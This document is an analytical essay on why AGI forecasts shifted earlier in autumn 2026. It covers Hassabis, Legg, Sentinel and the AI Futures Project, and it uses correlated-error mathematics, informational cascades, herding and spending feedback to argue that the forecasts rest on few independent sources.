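Some evidence of this comes from 2026. To Vima quotes Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that AI able to improve itself could arrive "within the next two years, and possibly sooner". He signed the July statement, which is based on a similar expectation. Fortune reports that some people in the industry saw the late-summer training pauses as a direct result of the statement. One of them, a commentator known as Roon, asked companies to act "proactively" next time, which suggests he thought they had waited too long.

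OpenAI cited problems that had already occurred, such as the Hugging Face attack and the bad test results, so forecasts probably mattered less to what it decided. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence that forecasts affect decisions because, by Amodei's account, no incident caused it. But he was responding to how fast AI had already improved as well as to what he expected next.

Forecasts can also prompt a race, which makes an early date more likely. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field to improve its safety practices also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Governments can react in the same way. In September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and wanted to stay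 there.

This shows that fear of losing the lead affects decisions, but not that any particular forecast affected them. OpenAI's quick return to training and releasing models after each pause would fit a race towards superintelligence and ordinary competition for customers equally well.

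## Why forecasts go wrong together: the shift to earlier dates in autumn 2026

Between October and early December 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back some models, several well-known forecasters moved their dates for very capable AI earlier or repeated early dates they already held. They included two founders of Google DeepMind, the forecasting group Sentinel and the AI Futures Project. Their agreement is strong evidence if each of them worked out a date separately, but if most of them relied on the same report, it adds little to that report.

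### Who moved, and to what

In October, Demis Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." He uses the term in its usual broad sense. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* describes the hard test Hassabis has proposed for AGI, in which an AI trained only on what people knew by 1911 must derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

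澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) traces his statements through the year. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years, give or take one. June's window therefore ran from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and October's runs from late 2028 to late 2029. But Hassabis had also said three to five years in 2025, which meant 2028 to 2030. By repeating the same number of years in 2026 he had let his date slip by about a year, and October's statement put it back inside the old range. (Kanchwala notes that news outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures.)

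On 25 November, Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, and provisionally at 65 percent, according to Digg. He uses the term for a system that can do the kinds of thinking a typical person can, which is much easier than deriving general relativity. Legg had already given 2028 as the average of his forecast in a blog post at the end of 2011. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that his view went back to about 2001, when he read Ray Kurzweil's argument that computing power would keep growing exponentially.

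Nextgov/FCW reported in November that Sentinel, a team of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) links the new worries about superintelligence to AI speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop.

The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is the best documented. Three days after it came out, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was most of a decade away.

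| Forecaster | Date | What should arrive by then | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Late 2028 to late 2029 | All human cognitive abilities | Probably Google's own work |
| Legg | Before 2028 (65%) | A typical person's cognitive abilities | Originally, growth in computing power |
| Sentinel | About 2028 | Superhuman AI | Probably AI speeding up research |
| AI Futures Project | 2027 | A replacement for the best AI researchers | METR's report on Anthropic |
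| Patel | By 2030 | The best experts' abilities in every field | METR's report and progress in mathematics |

These forecasts agree less than their dates suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people mean different things by "timelines", from the day AI takes over AI research to the day everyone is dead. The same words can also refer to different years. In January 2025, Amodei said AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all tasks in two to three years. News reports compared this with Hassabis's "two to three years", but Hassabis's range starts 21 months later.

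Some forecasts give a date but don't define the event. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with just "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions each year, and by his own count two of the previous ten came true, five came partly true and three failed. This one will be hard to grade because it doesn't define AGI.

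### How much separate evidence there was

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before accounts for much of the shift. Lifland and colleagues call it their biggest single source, and Patel uses it as his first piece of evidence. Mowshowitz reports that many people reconsidered their dates because of it. Other forecasters use Anthropic's data directly. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, by GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, cites Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that AI leads, which rose from 1 to 26 percent in the five months to August. That figure and METR's both reflect the same company speeding up in the same months, so together they are little more than one piece of evidence.

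The mathematical results are more clearly separate, because anyone can check a proof without Anthropic's records. Patel had seen AI advance in fields where answers are easy to verify and asked what that implied for AI research. More results followed his essay. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists what AI helped produce in ten days of November, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two nearly simultaneous proofs in complexity theory and a candidate theory of quantum gravity. A 16-year-old student's AI system, run from a laptop, solved some smaller problems.

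Hassabis spoke about two weeks before METR published its report, so he must have had other reasons. 澎湃新闻 suggests that one was progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company he also runs. Isomorphic said in February that its new system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 at predicting how proteins bind to possible drugs in the hardest cases. It hoped to apply for its first human trial by the end of 2026. That is good evidence about AI in biology but weak evidence about AGI. Hassabis can also see Google's unreleased models, but outsiders can't check what he learned from them.

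So the five forecasts in the table rest on roughly three recent sources of evidence: Anthropic's internal data, the mathematics, and whatever Google's leaders have seen. OpenAI's data on its research agents might be a fourth. Legg's original reason, the growth in computing power, is much older, and most other forecasters had already taken it into account.

Counting the same evidence again each time another forecaster cites it can lead to large errors. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that METR's result is three times as likely if one arrives that year as if one doesn't. The result should then raise the odds to 3 to 4, or 43 percent. If the reader hears about it from five forecasters and counts it five times, the odds rise to 243 to 4, or 98 percent.

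### What ten forecasts are worth

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler examined this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). Suppose n forecasters are equally good, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one forecaster's error tells you nothing about another's. If r is 1, they all miss by the same amount. The variance of the average forecast, meaning its expected squared error, is

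(variance of a single forecast) × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent forecasters, this is just the single variance divided by n. The correlated group is therefore worth as many independent forecasters as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent ones. Adding more forecasters hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7.

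| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Suppose a typical forecaster's date for some milestone is off by four years. The average of ten dates with independent errors would typically be off by 1.3 years. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the average would typically be off by 3.2 years, and using a thousand forecasters would reduce that only to 3.1 years.

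The forecasters' disagreements don't reveal the shared part of their error, because it moves all their dates together. In this example, their dates would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 years around their average. Someone who assumed their errors were independent would expect the average of ten dates to be off by only 0.8 years, a quarter of the true expected error.

It therefore helps to find forecasters who are wrong for different reasons. Adding an eleventh forecaster whose errors were unrelated to the others' would make the group equivalent to 2.6 independent forecasters instead of 1.6, if the reader weighted the forecasts properly. Adding another thousand forecasters like the first ten would raise that number by only 0.1. An independent forecaster whose typical error was twice as large would still add 0.25.

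The formula assumes that everyone forecasts the same quantity, that nobody's forecasts are too early or too late on average, and that all the variances and correlations are equal. Clemen and Winkler also assumed that errors follow a bell curve. AGI forecasts fit these assumptions badly, because definitions differ and AGI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. Nobody can measure r for an event that hasn't happened, so 0.6 is only an illustration.

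### Shared charts, colleagues and suppliers

Forecasters' errors can be correlated even if they don't copy each other. The simplest reason is that they use the same data. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's time horizon trend "the best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting when AI will automate coding. They moved to earlier dates that month partly because METR had released a new version of its measurements, which showed a faster trend. An error in that version would have affected everyone who extended the curve.

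Many forecasters have also worked together or for the same companies. Hassabis and Legg have been colleagues since they founded DeepMind in 2010. *AI 2027* lists "experience at OpenAI" among its sources, and opens by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write his essay. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, also warned in November of very rapid progress soon, and METR grew out of a research center he founded. People in a small field naturally know each other, so an argument that convinces one of them will soon reach the rest.

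The selection effect that favors founders who forecast early dates also applies to their staff. Fortune (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI program at Cambridge University, as saying that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to join the companies betting on them. Two employees who have never discussed AGI may therefore make the same mistake, because both took the job believing in the methods.

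The companies also share investors and suppliers. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has invested in Anthropic while competing with it. When the same investors reward the same growth story, companies have a reason to tell it. If memory makers deliver too few chips, every company's next model may be late, and every forecast that assumed enough compute will give too early a date, even if the companies made their forecasts independently.

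### Learning from others, and safety in agreeing

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) how reasonable people can repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose people announce one after another whether they expect AGI early or late. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70 percent of the time. Each also hears what the earlier people said, but not why.

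The first person says what her evidence suggests. Suppose the second person agrees with her. The third should then agree too, even if his own evidence points the other way, because he is outvoted two to one. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have said the same thing whatever his evidence was, so she should follow the first two as well. From then on, nobody's private evidence affects what anyone says. If the first two people disagree, their statements cancel out and the process starts again with the third. (This assumes that people trust their own evidence in a tie.)

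The group settles on the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time, whatever its size. If 51 people pooled their evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 0.1 percent of the time.

AI forecasters usually say more than "early" or "late". Someone who gives 45 percent when everyone else gives 65 shows her doubts, and the AI Futures Project publishes its inputs, so readers can see which ones come from METR. The model better describes how people respond to "AGI 2027" when it is given without a probability or inputs.

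Cascades are also fragile, because a long line of people who agree may have only two people's evidence behind them, so one convincing public fact can change everyone's mind. The later dates that many people held until November could have been a cascade of this kind. Mowshowitz thinks people should have made many of the revisions months earlier, and asks why they needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace.

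In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein argued that people may also agree to protect their reputations. In their model, skilled managers all see the same real evidence, unskilled managers see only noise, and employers can't tell which is which. If two managers agree and are both wrong, their employers may conclude that the evidence was misleading, but a manager who is wrong alone looks unskilled. So a manager who doubts what the others are doing may still do it.

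Todd recalls that when he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many people accused him of believing chief executives' hype. If such criticism kept others from publishing early dates, public forecasts before November would have been later than private ones. By the end of November, the pressure may have favored early dates instead, at least among people who write about AI for a living. But some commentators benefit from standing out, since a surprising date gets more attention.

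### Spending that answers spending

People also often cite large technology companies' spending on data centers as a sign that the companies expect very capable AI soon. Fortune reported in October that for 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, that is as much as $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025.

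Each company also responds to what the others spend, so these are not four independent judgments. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on the Access podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be "very unfortunate", but that he saw more risk in spending too little. If superintelligence turned out to be possible in three years and Meta had built for five, he said, the company would be badly placed for what he considered the most important technology.

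The newsvendor rule shows how this can raise spending without changing anyone's forecast. Suppose a company's median forecast is fivefold growth in demand, with a 25 percent chance of more than eightfold growth. If a missing unit of compute costs as much as an idle one, the company should order for fivefold growth. Then a rival announces a huge data center. Customers whom the company turns away can now go to the rival and may never return, so a missing unit now costs three times as much as an idle one. The company should now order for eightfold growth, which is 60 percent more compute. The rival then has the same reason to increase its own order.

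Forecasters are right to include the spending in their models, because more compute makes faster progress possible. But someone who cites the spending and the forecast dates based on it as separate signs that AGI is near is counting the spending twice.

### Did the forecasters copy each other?

Forecasters can also agree because they have all observed the same facts, so their agreement in autumn 2026 isn't by itself evidence of herding. Several cases also don't fit herding well.

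Hassabis and Amodei disagreed on stage at Davos in January 2026. Amodei stood by his forecast of AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis gave AGI a 50 percent chance by the end of the decade. He argued that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because results are easy to verify, while natural science needs experiments and someone who can ask the right question. Both men run leading AI companies and had seen the same public charts, but these shared motives and data did not lead them to the same forecast. Even Hassabis's October date is more than a year later than Amodei's.

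Legg first gave his date before METR or Anthropic existed, so he can't have taken it from either. That makes him the most independent forecaster in the table, but his record is less impressive than it looks, because many people have named a year for AGI and those whose dates have already passed get less attention. Journalists quote Legg because 2028 still seems possible.

People who read the same evidence in November also reached different conclusions. Mowshowitz knew both METR's report and the AI Futures Project's update but still put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent, and he worried that some people were overreacting. Lee reports that experts on FRI's LEAP panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI in an earlier survey, from April and May. AGI here meant AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost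 of a person. That survey came before the autumn, so it doesn't show what the panel thinks now.

Forecasters have also moved together toward later dates. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, told Patel that AGI was still a decade away. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported in January that Kokotajlo had moved his date later. Dates will move in both directions whether forecasters follow the evidence or fashion.

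The order of events gives a better clue. Altman and Hassabis announced that they had changed their minds before METR published its report. The AI Futures Project, which has no access to the companies' internal data, wrote in August that its forecasts "haven't changed much", then moved them sharply earlier five days after the report. So the people with inside information moved first, and outsiders followed once METR, an independent organization, had confirmed part of what the companies were saying. Waiting for that confirmation is reasonable for someone who distrusts company leaders' motives, but people waiting for an early date to become respectable would have behaved the same way.

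Shared evidence probably explains most of the shift, because the forecasters who gave detailed reasons mostly cited METR's numbers or the mathematics rather than each other's dates. But shared evidence can mislead everyone as easily as copying can. If the true speedup is near the bottom of METR's range, forecasts that relied on its central estimate were too early. The mathematics doesn't eliminate this risk, because Patel's argument depends on AI research being enough like mathematics. If Hassabis's distinction at Davos also applies to choosing research directions, the proofs and Anthropic's coding data could both make full automation look closer than it is.

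### Telling shared evidence from copying

FRI could separate the two explanations with an experiment on its panel. It would first ask everyone privately for a date. Then it would give everyone METR's report, and give a random half of the panel the new dates from Hassabis, Legg and the others as well. Suppose the median starts at 2050, and moves to 2042 among panelists who saw only the report and to 2036 among those who also saw the dates. The report would then account for eight years of the change and other people's opinions for six. The experiment would work best with panelists who hadn't already read about the report, and such panelists may be hard to find by December.

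Researchers could also estimate r from near-term questions that have already resolved. They would calculate how strongly each pair of forecasters' errors on the same questions were correlated, then compare pairs who had worked for the same company with pairs who hadn't. This would need many more unrelated questions than the seven in AI Digest's survey. An r estimated from one-year questions might not apply to AGI, but it would be better than guessing 0.6.

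If the forecasters who shifted to earlier dates in November predict AI's progress in the first half of 2027 better than those who didn't, on the same questions, that would suggest they had learned something from the evidence. Results from one half-year will not settle this, though, because the questions won't be independent of each other.
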